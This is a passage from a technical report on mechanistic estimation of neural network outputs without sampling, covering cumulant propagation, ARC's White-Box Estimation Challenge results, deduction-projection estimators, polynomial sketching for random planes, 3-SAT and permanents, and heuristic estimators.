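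With cumulant propagation, however, errors can grow exponentially as they pass through chaotic layers. Large weights also push tanh neurons into saturation, where the output is nearly always close to −1 or +1. If both values are equally likely, the activation is almost a random sign, and its fourth cumulant is close to −2 times the squared variance, the lowest value that Amoretti and Brattan's inequality allows. A low-order expansion around a Gaussian describes such an activation poorly, unless the next layer averages over many such neurons that are only weakly correlated.

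### Depth and width in the theory of random networks

The ratio L/n had already appeared in the theory that fixes the input and averages over random weights. Hanin developed several of the ideas with Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida in their 2022 monograph *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, and later proved sharper versions. At fixed depth, he shows that cumulants of order 2k shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵏ⁻¹ and that odd ones vanish. What depth does to them is clearest at order four. One third of the fourth cumulant of a neuron's total, κ, satisfies, up to smaller terms,

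κ(next layer) = T/n + χ²κ(this layer).

A layer of n neurons contributes T/n, and χ is the factor by which a small change in the variance passes to the next layer. In a critical ReLU network χ is 1, so the contributions don't fade, and over L layers they add up to TL/n. When the totals have variance 1, T/n is the 5/n per layer mentioned earlier. Contributions of order 1/nᵏ often grow like Lᵏ, so L/n is a better measure of effective depth than L.

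Hanin also describes what happens to ReLU networks when L and n both grow and L/n approaches a fixed number ξ. For a given input, the output is distributed like a Gaussian times a random factor

exp(−5ξ/4 + Z√(5ξ/4)),

where Z is an independent standard Gaussian. With 12 layers of width 256, a change of one standard deviation in Z multiplies the output by about 1.3. At width 16 it multiplies the output by 2.6. The expansion around a Gaussian becomes useless at high orders in this limit, however small ξ is, because the factor multiplies the moment of order 2k by exp(5k(k − 1)ξ/2). At ξ = 12/256, this is 1.3 for the fourth moment but nearly 40,000 for the twentieth.

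For critical tanh networks, Hanin finds that the rescaled cumulants of orders 4, 6 and 8 are about 0.67ξ, 1.87ξ² and 27.8ξ³. At ξ = 0.1 they equal 0.067, 0.019 and 0.028, so the eighth-order cumulant is larger than the sixth. He conjectures that the same pattern of powers of ξ continues at all orders.

These coefficients are not the c_K of cumulant propagation. The random factor in Hanin's limit varies from network to network, and an algorithm that reads a network's weights can largely work out its value for that network. Hanin's results don't prove the conjecture, but they make it natural to expect L/n in the error, since in both settings each layer adds small effects that later layers preserve.

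A first correction can still be accurate for fairly narrow networks. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, study the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small training step on one input changes the output on another. They use diagrams to correct its infinite-width statistics, and their first-order results match those of sampled networks from a width of about 20. For ReLUs, the corrections to the kernel's average value are zero when both inputs are the same. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) expands around zero training time, whereas most earlier work expanded around infinite width.

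Another remedy is resummation, which replaces an infinite family of terms with a closed formula. Cumulant propagation already uses it, through Hermite coefficients and power cumulants, but the error still grows with depth. Wu and colleagues believe that some algorithm without sampling can avoid that growth, but they leave the problem open. They also don't know whether any such algorithm can match sampling on a network of fixed width as the required error goes to zero.

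## How the estimates compare with sampling

The theorems don't give the constants, so only measurement can show which method needs less computation at a particular width and depth. Wu and colleagues ran every version of cumulant propagation, with K from 1 to 4, on random ReLU networks of width 4 to 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights for each setting. To find the true average outputs, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs, which takes far more computation than any of the algorithms.

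Each error here is a mean squared error divided by the variance of a single output. Sampling with N runs therefore has an error of exactly 1/N, and an error of one millionth equals that of sampling with a million runs. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations. Since sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of operations, beating sampling by a factor of 100 means either having a hundredth of the error with the same number of operations or reaching the same error with a hundredth of the operations.

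### Random networks of width 256

With 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor is mostly between 10 and 100, and the advantage holds across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8 hidden layers, cumulant propagation starts to do worse than sampling when K reaches 4. By the operation counts given earlier, the factorized K = 4 algorithm then takes as much computation as six or seven million runs, so its error would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to beat sampling. The theory implies that it would beat sampling again on a wide enough network of the same depth.

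Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly, are a stronger baseline than plain sampling. One standard version, scrambled Sobol sequences, outperformed plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than the gain from cumulant propagation on the shallower networks.

Results were similar for two other activation functions, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). The tanh networks needed random biases, because without them every average output is zero by symmetry. For both functions, Wu and colleagues computed the Hermite coefficients by evaluating one-dimensional integrals at 100 points, which they concede is arguably not sample-free.

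They also removed the power cumulants and the full trace, without which errors in the variances persist at every width. At width 256, the simplified algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

Cumulant propagation generally compared less well with sampling when measured by running time on a graphics processor rather than by operation count, though it still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers. Most of the running time went to a small fraction of the operations, which the code carries out inefficiently in Python. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close much of the gap between the two measures.

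### Rare events

Sampling is weakest at estimating small probabilities. To test this case, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last activation function with a step function, which outputs 1 if a neuron's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The neuron's average output is then the probability that its total exceeds 3. They sorted 205 random networks into seven groups by this probability and ran the factorized K = 3 algorithm, which took about as much computation as 5,695 runs.

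A sample of 5,695 runs contains no instance of an event with probability 1 in 570,000 99 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it gives an estimate at least 100 times too high. The relative error (the root mean squared error divided by the probability) is 1,000 percent, so always guessing zero would be better, with an error of 100 percent. The K = 3 algorithm had a relative error under 30 percent at such probabilities. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

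Two of the alternatives made better use of the samples. The first estimated the mean and variance of each total from the samples and assumed a Gaussian. The second also estimated the third cumulant and used it in the Hermite expansion. For events too rare to appear in the samples, the second method was more accurate than the first, and cumulant propagation was more accurate than both. So the third cumulant helps, and cumulant propagation computes it better from the weights than sampling does with the same amount of compute.

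Even a small third cumulant can change a tail probability substantially. Suppose a total has variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1. If its mean is 1, the correction h(3)κ₃/6 changes the mean activation of a ReLU by only 0.4 percent. If its mean is 0, the same correction raises the estimated probability of exceeding 3 from 0.00135 to 0.00194, an increase of 44 percent. For a threshold of 5, the Gaussian probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the correction is 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, twice as large as the term it corrects. A third cumulant of −0.1 would make that estimate negative. A low-order expansion around a Gaussian is therefore unreliable far enough into the tail, and at the smallest probabilities in the test no method did much better than guessing zero.

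In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared mechanistic and other methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from language models. One of their methods resembles the Gaussian extrapolation above.

### A public contest

In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to the public. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) presented the contest as a step toward estimates for trained networks. They wrote that ARC's own methods break down with depth, but that they were very confident of large improvements. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activations in its last layer, within a fixed budget of operations. The score is the mean squared error times the fraction of the budget used, with a minimum fraction of one tenth in the later rounds.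 The rules allow any method, including sampling, but Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of width 256. The first main round, which AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced for 18 June, kept the width and raised the depth to 32 layers. Its budget would allow about 65,000 runs of the network.

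Cumulant propagation works poorly for this shape. The K = 2 algorithm uses one or two percent of the budget, but its error is about 100 times that of plain sampling with the full budget. K = 3 would take about twice the budget, and K = 4 would take hundreds of times as much as the budget allows.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the strongest methods in the first round tended to be variations on sampling. Of the round's $50,000 in prizes, $40,000 was for the best scores, whatever the method, and $10,000 was for the best algorithmic idea. For the algorithmic prize, the Alignment Research Center was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026).

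The details come from contestants' own reports, many written with the help of language models. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveys the published methods. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so only the input's direction needs sampling, and the average length has an exact formula. Four teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Two directions from different sets always have a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16, so no two directions are close together. In one team's comparison, random inputs gave nearly three times the error of this design.

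An entry by skye_nygaard (2026) had an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling, and used 64 percent of the budget. According to jamesrahenry, another contestant proved that, at least in the infinite-width theory, no fixed set of points of this size with positive weights can improve on the design by more than about 0.02 percent. A larger gain would need negative weights or points chosen for the particular network.

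Some teams still used analytic estimates alongside sampling. One team used them to correct its samples at the ninth layer, which lowered the final error by 18 percent. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an entry that samples through the first 31 layers and uses an analytic estimate for the last one.

AIcrowd's final public rescoring removed two entries whose errors no published method could explain. The entry then in first place had an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ at about half the budget. In mid-August, jamesrahenry knew of no public account of its method.

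In a separate test, jamesrahenry compared an analytic estimate with sampling that used the same amount of compute, which allowed only 2n runs at width n, or 512 at width 256. With 12 layers, the analytic estimate was more accurate at every width tested. Sampling matched its accuracy at fewer than 24 layers for width 64, about 32 for width 256 and 48 or more for width 1,024. This pattern is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conjectured bound. If the K = 2 error is proportional to (L/n)², it equals 1/(2n) at a depth L proportional to √n. If that depth is 32 layers at width 256, it is 16 at width 64 and 64 at width 1,024.

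### What goes wrong at 32 layers

Several contestants tried to find out which missing quantity caused the error at depth, mainly by replacing one estimated quantity at every layer with its true value, found from a very large number of samples, and measuring how the final error changed. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) describes this test for the K = 2 algorithm, and *The Compendium* (trim_qewas, 2026) describes it for a similar estimator with fitted constants. The table gives the final error as a multiple of its value before the replacement.

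| Quantities set to their true values | Henry | trim_qewas |
|---|---|---|
| means | 0.03 | not given |
| variances | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| variances and covariances | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| means, variances and covariances | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Correcting the means removes nearly all the error, while correcting only the variances makes it several times larger. According to Henry, each layer adds a new error to the means, which the errors in the covariances partly cancel, so correcting only the covariances removes that cancellation. The constants in trim_qewas's estimator would have the same effect, because they are fitted to the estimator's usual errors, not to the true values.

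The cancellation also means that corrections that reduce the error from a single layer can increase the final error. Henry used the true third and fourth cumulants of individual neurons to correct the means, which cut the error added by one layer from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Applying these corrections at every layer, along with similar ones to the covariances, raised the final error from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. Corrections fitted to the estimator's accumulated errors reduced the final error to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, but they relied on 4,096 sampled inputs.

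With the true means and covariances at every layer, Henry's error was still 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and trim_qewas's was roughly 0.8 × 10⁻⁶. The census gives about the same figure, 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, for the learned estimator in Pepper (2026), *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*. Plain sampling reaches 0.65 × 10⁻⁶, but only by using the full budget. With equal compute, according to the census, sampling would have 4.7 times the error of Pepper's estimator with true means and covariances. The estimator's advantage would be only a factor of 1.4 to 2 on the contest's score, which gives no extra credit for using less than a tenth of the budget. Adding each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants to the true means and covariances cut trim_qewas's error by a further factor of about five.

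The errors appear in the means, but they arise because the totals are not Gaussian. Much of the departure from a Gaussian comes from joint cumulants of different neurons. Henry used the true third-order cumulants of ten networks at layer 8 to estimate the means of the next layer. The error was 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ with a Gaussian assumption, 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ with only the cumulants in which a neuron repeats, and 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ with all of them. trim_qewas estimates that dependence between neurons accounts for 96 percent of the departure from a Gaussian.

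One team kept K = 3 and rebuilt the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from at most four fitted patterns. According to the census, this method's error on 30 networks was 77 percent below that of K = 3 and 48 percent below that of K = 4, for about half the budget. Its error was still eight times that of the structured sampling design. The same measurements extend the test of the depth conjecture to networks an eighth as deep as they are wide. The error grew as depth to the power 2.7 at K = 3 and 4.1 at K = 4, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4.

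### Wider and shallower networks

For the second round, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget again allows about 65,000 runs. In September, 504aldo, a contestant then in about tenth place, published *Everything we tried*, a full account of an estimator built on the factorized K = 3 algorithm. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the code, and 504aldo directed the experiments.

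| Method | Mean squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| K = 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| with third-order cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| with a fourth-order term | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| final version | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

The third-order cumulants cut the error by a factor of 88. The fourth-order term halved the remaining error with almost no extra computation. It sets a whole matrix of fourth-order quantities to a multiple of the covariances, with one fitted number per layer. The final version is about 56 times as accurate as sampling with the full budget and uses a quarter of the operations, so its score is more than 200 times better.

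The original K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo tried many ways to discard part of the third-order tensor. The failures show which parts matter:

- Correcting only the skewness and similar features of individual neurons left the error at 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁶, no better than K = 2.
- Passing on only the older third-order cumulants in which a neuron repeats gave an error of 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The activation step uses only such cumulants, but the next layer's weights mix in those of three different neurons.
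- Keeping only the contributions that arose in the last four or five layers gave between 1.4 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so effects from early layers still matter at the output.

Contributions from older layers do become simpler with depth, and 504aldo could store them in far fewer dimensions with little loss.

These results fit the error budgets from the first round. In both, correcting neurons one at a time fails, and the later means depend on information in the joint third-order cumulants. But these results come from networks with a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64, compared with 1/8 in the first round, and they don't show that the same estimator would beat structured sampling at 32 layers and width 256.

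The leading entries in September had slightly smaller errors, 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, using about 15 percent of the budget. 504aldo did not know how these entries worked. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC had said in July that it expected cumulant methods to beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run.

Submissions closed on 17 October, and the prizes were to be based on performance on a new set of networks. A contestant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but searches in early December found no final ranking or description of the winning methods. AIcrowd has promised a report with the final results and a classification of the methods.

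## Choosing terms by what the rest of the computation needs

In the second round of ARC's contest, 504aldo found by trial and error which parts of the third-order cumulants the later layers depend on. Ranking terms by order isn't enough to identify these parts, because how much a correlation matters depends on what the computation does next. For the three signs X, Y and XY from the start of the report, the third cumulant doesn't affect the average result if the next step adds them, but it equals the average result if the next step multiplies them. ARC has a systematic way to choose terms for a group of simpler problems, in which the rest of the computation is drawn at random from a known distribution.

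### Exact steps and simplifications

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) describes the general type of algorithm. ("Wu and colleagues" refers to Wilson Wu.) A deduction-projection estimator splits a long computation into short steps. It carries out each step exactly (the deduction), then replaces the result with the closest member of some simpler family (the projection). Only the projections introduce approximation, but without them the intermediate results would soon become too complicated to handle. Specifying an estimator requires choosing what it tracks, which simpler family it uses and what "closest" means.

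In a network, it is natural to track the distribution of each layer's activations. If we approximate this distribution with a Gaussian and measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another), the closest Gaussian has the same means and covariances. This gives covariance propagation, the K = 2 method with exact covariances. Statisticians use a similar procedure, assumed density filtering, to update an estimate after each new measurement.

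We can also choose how often to project. Gabriel Wu considers applying the ReLU to one neuron at a time and projecting after each one, which needs only simple formulas. He expects this to be less accurate than handling a whole layer at once, because the Gaussian approximation gets worse with every projection.

ARC describes cumulant propagation at every order as an estimator of this type. The description fits less well above order two, because the simplified state is then a list of cumulants that no distribution has. The algorithm also computes only the terms it will keep, rather than computing the exact cumulants and then discarding some.

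### Random planes, one at a time

ARC developed its method for choosing projections on a problem about planes. The problem is to find the probability that a random vector x lies on the positive side of k planes through the origin of n-dimensional space. Each plane is perpendicular to a random direction vₜ, so the condition is that vₜ·x ≥ 0 for every t. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a first layer are active. The arcsine formula for two neurons solves the case of two planes, but there is no comparable formula for large k. Assuming that the k conditions are independent gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ.

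The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* outlines an algorithm that takes one plane at a time and multiplies in a function hₜ(x), which is 1 if x is on the positive side of plane t and 0 otherwise.

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next hₜ.
3. Replace the product with the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to it in mean squared error over random x.
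4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every plane, then return the average of the last polynomial.

With d = 1, one can follow the calculation by hand. Only the direction of x matters, so x can be a standard Gaussian vector. The best linear approximation to h₁ is

1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + r₁₂/(2π), where r₁₂ = v₁·v₂ is the correlation between v₁·x and v₂·x. This is the independence estimate plus the first correction from the two-neuron series. For three planes, the algorithm returns

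1/8 + (r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃)/(4π),

and the exact answer has the arcsine of each r in place of r.

The choice of terms first differs from a ranking by order when there are four planes. The exact expansion contains the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃, all with the same coefficient. The linear version keeps only r₁₂r₃₄, because it can finish with planes 1 and 2 before it starts on planes 3 and 4. In each of the other products, both correlations link the first pair of planes to the second. In general, the algorithm keeps a correction if, at every stage, at most d of its correlations link planes already multiplied in to planes still to come. A product such as r₁₂r₃₄r₅₆r₇₈ is therefore kept even at d = 1, although it involves eight planes.

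The table shows the algorithm's results for planes whose correlations are all 0.5. The exact probability in this case is 1/(k + 1), because each vₜ·x behaves like (zₜ − z₀)/√2 for independent Gaussians z₀, …, zₖ. These differences are all positive when z₀ is the smallest of the k + 1 numbers.

| Planes | Independence | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.3296 | 0.3296 | 0.3333 |
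| 3 | 0.1250 | 0.2444 | 0.2444 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1882 | 0.1953 | 0.2000 |

When n is large, random directions in n-dimensional space are much closer to perpendicular, with correlations of about 1/√n, so the omitted corrections are far smaller than here.

### Keeping to the sampling budget

Suppose sampling would use 1/ε² random vectors. The algorithm sets d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With n = 256 and 100,000 vectors, d is 2, because 256² is 65,536 and 256³ is about 17 million. A quadratic polynomial in 256 variables has 33,153 coefficients, so it is easy to store.

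Updating it quickly is harder. Sampling takes about n/ε² operations on each plane, or 25.6 million in this example. Linear regression on the monomials 1, x₁, x₁², x₁x₂ and so on is the obvious way to find the closest polynomial, but it takes far more operations because monomials overlap. For example, the average of x₁² is 1, so dropping an x₁² term means adjusting the constant. Regression accounts for these overlaps with a matrix that has a row and a column for every coefficient. Here that matrix has about 1.1 billion entries, and in general the computation grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for sampling.

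The Alignment Research Center (ARC) solved this by switching to Hermite polynomials. These are uncorrelated with one another, so deleting every term of degree above d, without changing the rest, gives the closest polynomial of degree d. The function hₜ depends on x only through vₜ·x, so multiplying by it only requires multiplying copies of vₜ into the old coefficients or summing the old coefficients against vₜ. The algorithm takes on the order of k(log 1/ε)²/ε² operations in total, compared with kn/ε² for sampling. It is too slow only when 1/ε exceeds 2 to the power √n, a far stricter tolerance than ARC is mainly interested in.

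### The sketching problem

Why should a polynomial of low degree be the right thing to keep? After some of the planes, write g for the product so far and f for the product of the factors still to come. ARC calls these the head and the tail. The answer is E[fg], so g matters only through its average against f. The projection should therefore find a simpler function g̃ for which

E[f g̃] ≈ E[f g]

for a typical tail f. ARC's name for this is mechanistic L² sketching. "Mechanistic" rules out storing the values of g at randomly chosen points, and L² refers to measuring functions by their mean square.

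The actual tail is known, but using it in full would mean doing the whole calculation. The method uses only its distribution. Let e = g − g̃ be what the projection discards. The squared error, averaged over random tails, is

E[e(x) K(x,y) e(y)], with K(x,y) = E[f(x) f(y)],

where x and y are independent random inputs and the average in K is over tails. One can treat the kernel K as an enormous matrix with a row and a column for every input. It has eigenfunctions in place of eigenvectors, and discarding an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ causes a mean squared error of λ times that function's mean square. The best sketch of a given size therefore keeps the components of g along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. This is principal component analysis applied to the possible tails. A large component of g can be worthless if random tails hardly ever overlap with it.

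A random plane has both x and y on its positive side with probability 1/2 − θ/(2π), where θ is the angle between x and y. This is the two-neuron formula with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. If m random planes remain, the kernel is the m-th power of this probability.

Because the kernel depends only on the angle, rotating x and y together leaves it unchanged. Its eigenfunctions are therefore polynomials called spherical harmonics, and all those of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. So ranking by degree follows from the symmetry of the tail.

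The symmetry also limits the error. A kernel's eigenvalues add up to the average of f², and at n = 256 about 2.8 million eigenfunctions of degree three share a single eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue is at most the average of f² divided by 2.8 million. The limit is lower for higher degrees. With d = 2, each projection therefore adds at most about as much error as sampling with 2.8 million vectors, while the algorithm only had to match sampling with 100,000.

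Just before the last plane, the kernel's eigenvalue for degree two is exactly zero, because a step function has no second-degree Hermite term. The algorithm could then discard all 32,895 quadratic components of the head without any loss, however large they are, which a fixed cutoff would miss. When two planes remain, the same components do matter, which is why degrees 1 and 2 give the same result for three planes in the table but different results for four.

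The full trace that Wu and colleagues use in cumulant propagation relies on the same rotational symmetry, this time in the next layer's weights.

### Counting solutions and permanents

The same method works for other products of random factors. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of n variables, each true or false, and each factor is a clause such as "a or b or not c". A clause equals 1 if at least one of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The average of the product of k clauses is the fraction of assignments that satisfy all of them, and multiplying that fraction by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions.

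A single clause holds with probability 7/8, so if clauses were independent, k of them would all hold with probability (7/8)ᵏ. With 20 variables and 80 clauses, this gives an estimate of about 24 solutions. But clauses that share variables aren't independent. If two clauses have only the condition "a" in common, both hold with probability 50/64 instead of 49/64. If one contains "a" and the other "not a", the probability is 48/64. These corrections cancel on average over random formulas, much as they do over random weights in a network, but they generally don't cancel for a particular formula.

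Random clauses are equally likely to contain any variable, negated or not, so the kernel depends only on how many variables two assignments agree on. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, the eigenfunctions are products of distinct variables, such as x₁x₄x₇, again sorted by degree. Wilson Wu worked out a general theory of such cases using Gelfand pairs, a type of symmetry strong enough to determine the eigenfunctions in advance. Mike Winer, also at ARC, found another algorithm for 3-SAT that simulates random walks. It needs less symmetry, because the coefficients of each factor can have any size as long as their signs are random.

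Counting solutions is also an old problem in statistical physics. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a 1996 prediction by physicists gives the number of solutions when the ratio of clauses to variables is below a certain threshold. That result describes random formulas with a given ratio, while ARC's algorithms take one specific formula and are meant to estimate how its count differs from the typical one.

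Permanents have turned out to be harder. *Approximating Permanent of Random Matrices with Vanishing Mean* (Ji, Jin and Lu, 2021) defines the permanent of an n × n matrix as a sum over all ways to match each row with a different column, where each matching contributes the product of its n entries. Dividing by n! turns the sum into the average, over random matchings, of a product with one factor per row.

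If the entries are random signs, sampling is easy to beat. The n! products are pairwise uncorrelated, so their average has a mean square of 1/n!, which is the mean squared error of guessing zero. For a 10 × 10 matrix, guessing zero is more accurate than averaging any practical sample, because sampling needs about 3.6 million matchings to do as well.

With entries of 0 and 1, the products are correlated, and no two rows can use the same column. Suppose a 3 × 3 matrix has 1s in the first column and 0s elsewhere. A randomly chosen entry in each row has a one-third chance of being 1, so treating the rows as independent gives an estimate of 3! × (1/3)³, or about 0.22. The permanent is 0, because only one row can use the first column. The symmetry of this problem doesn't quite fit the theory of Gelfand pairs, and ARC's algorithm still performs much worse than sampling. For the planes and for 3-SAT,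 ARC's algorithms match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, as the matching sampling principle (ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimate can always match or beat sampling) would predict.

### Tails without symmetry

The sketching problem has a solution for any kernel, but the algorithm also has to find the eigenfunctions and project onto them quickly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has managed this only when the factors are simple and symmetric enough. If the planes' directions come from a Gaussian distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix, the kernel depends on more than the angle, and degree is no longer a reliable guide to usefulness. ARC has no general solution, but it believes it has solved the case with one special direction, apart from some details, because the problem is still symmetric under rotations around that direction.

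Learned planes are a more serious difficulty. If training makes the second direction the exact opposite of the first, no region lies on the positive side of both planes, but the linear version of the algorithm returns 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. Training can reliably produce such a pair, but independent random directions in a high-dimensional space almost never do, so these cases barely affect the error guarantee, which is an average over random planes. ARC doesn't know whether an estimator for learned planes would need advice about what training had done, or whether the problem is simple enough to solve without it.

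The method can also fail for random weights if the computation reuses them. A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix W at every step, so the head depends on the same weights as the tail, and one can't average over the tail while holding the head fixed. Reusing weights can have a large effect. If W stretches some pattern of activations by a factor of 1.5 without changing its direction, then ten applications of W, ignoring the activation function, stretch it by a factor of 58. Ten independent matrices generally wouldn't keep stretching the same pattern.

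Gabriel Wu built a deduction-projection estimator for the accuracy of one small recurrent network trained on a toy task, using mixtures of Gaussians as the simpler family of distributions. In his experiments, training the network to maximize such estimates often worked better than using the standard cross-entropy loss. The problem is open for random recurrent networks in general. The Alignment Research Center expects it to be much harder than for feedforward networks, because recurrent networks can carry out any computation and are far more likely to contain interesting structure by chance.

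## When a truncated expansion counts as an explanation

An accurate estimate of a network's average output does not necessarily explain it. Sampling, for example, can give the right number without giving any reason for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that correlation expansions can also explain why a network behaves as it does. The explanation would be a list of the correlations that matter, together with a rule for turning the list into a prediction. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three challenges: making this notion of explanation precise, finding such explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour has the same explanation.

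### Estimates that respond to arguments

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. They modelled the definition on proof checkers, which take a statement and a supposed proof. If the proof fails, the checker doesn't determine whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and may revise it when given another argument. In a correlation expansion, each argument specifies a correlation to include, and with no arguments the estimate comes from the presumption of independence.

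The definition allows very bad estimators, so Christiano and colleagues also list properties that a good one should have. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Given a proof that a quantity is never negative, the estimator should not return a negative number. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate. Taking the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible violates the sum property. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule estimates AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2 each, so the estimates sum to 2, although the four quantities always sum to 1. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each. Cumulant propagation satisfies the sum property but not the one about proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for the average of a square.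 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted.

### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

Their running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a sensible estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 90. Computing the first digit, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, and computing the second, which is 4, brings it back to 90. After all twenty computations, the estimate is the true value, 78. Before any of them, there is no reason to expect the estimate to move in one direction rather than the other.

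Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of that set. The simplest formal version of the requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The current estimate should equal the current best guess of what a later estimate will be. A stronger version also requires that the estimator's errors, by its own calculation, are uncorrelated with any estimate it could make from the arguments it has. Otherwise, adding a multiple of a correlated estimate would improve accuracy.

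Both versions require the estimator to estimate its own output. A program could therefore pass the test by treating such questions as a special case, even if it estimates other quantities badly. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest refers to the estimator's own code.

The 2024 paper therefore tried replacing the outer G with an average over a known distribution of problems. An estimate f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

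E[(Y − f)X] = 0,

which means that adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce its mean squared error. Linear regression on a set of predictors always gives an estimate with this property. The difficulty is computing the regression.

One of the paper's two test cases is itself a correlation expansion. The average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero is a sum over all the ways to pair them up. For four variables, it is

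E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃,

where cᵢⱼ is the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ. With 20 variables there are about 655 million pairings, so a practical estimate includes only some of them or groups them cleverly. Suppose two people have each found a large set of pairings whose total is easy to compute. Combining the two totals by regression requires the number of pairings that appear in both sets. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting these is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast method. They conjecture that more complicated ways of combining the totals can't be both fast and accurate either. Random sampling of pairings gives an approximate answer, but their algorithm can become very slow when the two sets overlap heavily.

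The other test case is the permanent. For the earlier 3 × 3 matrix with 1s in the first column and 0s elsewhere, treating the rows as independent gives an estimate of 0.22, while treating the columns as independent gives the correct answer, 0. A third estimate, from the average of all nine entries, is also 0.22. Regression can combine the three, but it gives negative results for some matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents cannot be negative. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the third. It gives 0 here and is never negative for such matrices, but it fails the accuracy condition. Christiano and colleagues also had no principled way to choose the distribution of problems. They kept the principle but gave up on accuracy as a formal version of it.

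Another open problem is cherry-picking. If someone adds up only the positive terms of a long sum, they can compute every term correctly and still get an estimate that is far too high. A truncated expansion has the same weakness unless the rule for choosing terms is independent of the answer someone wants.

### What "mechanistic" means

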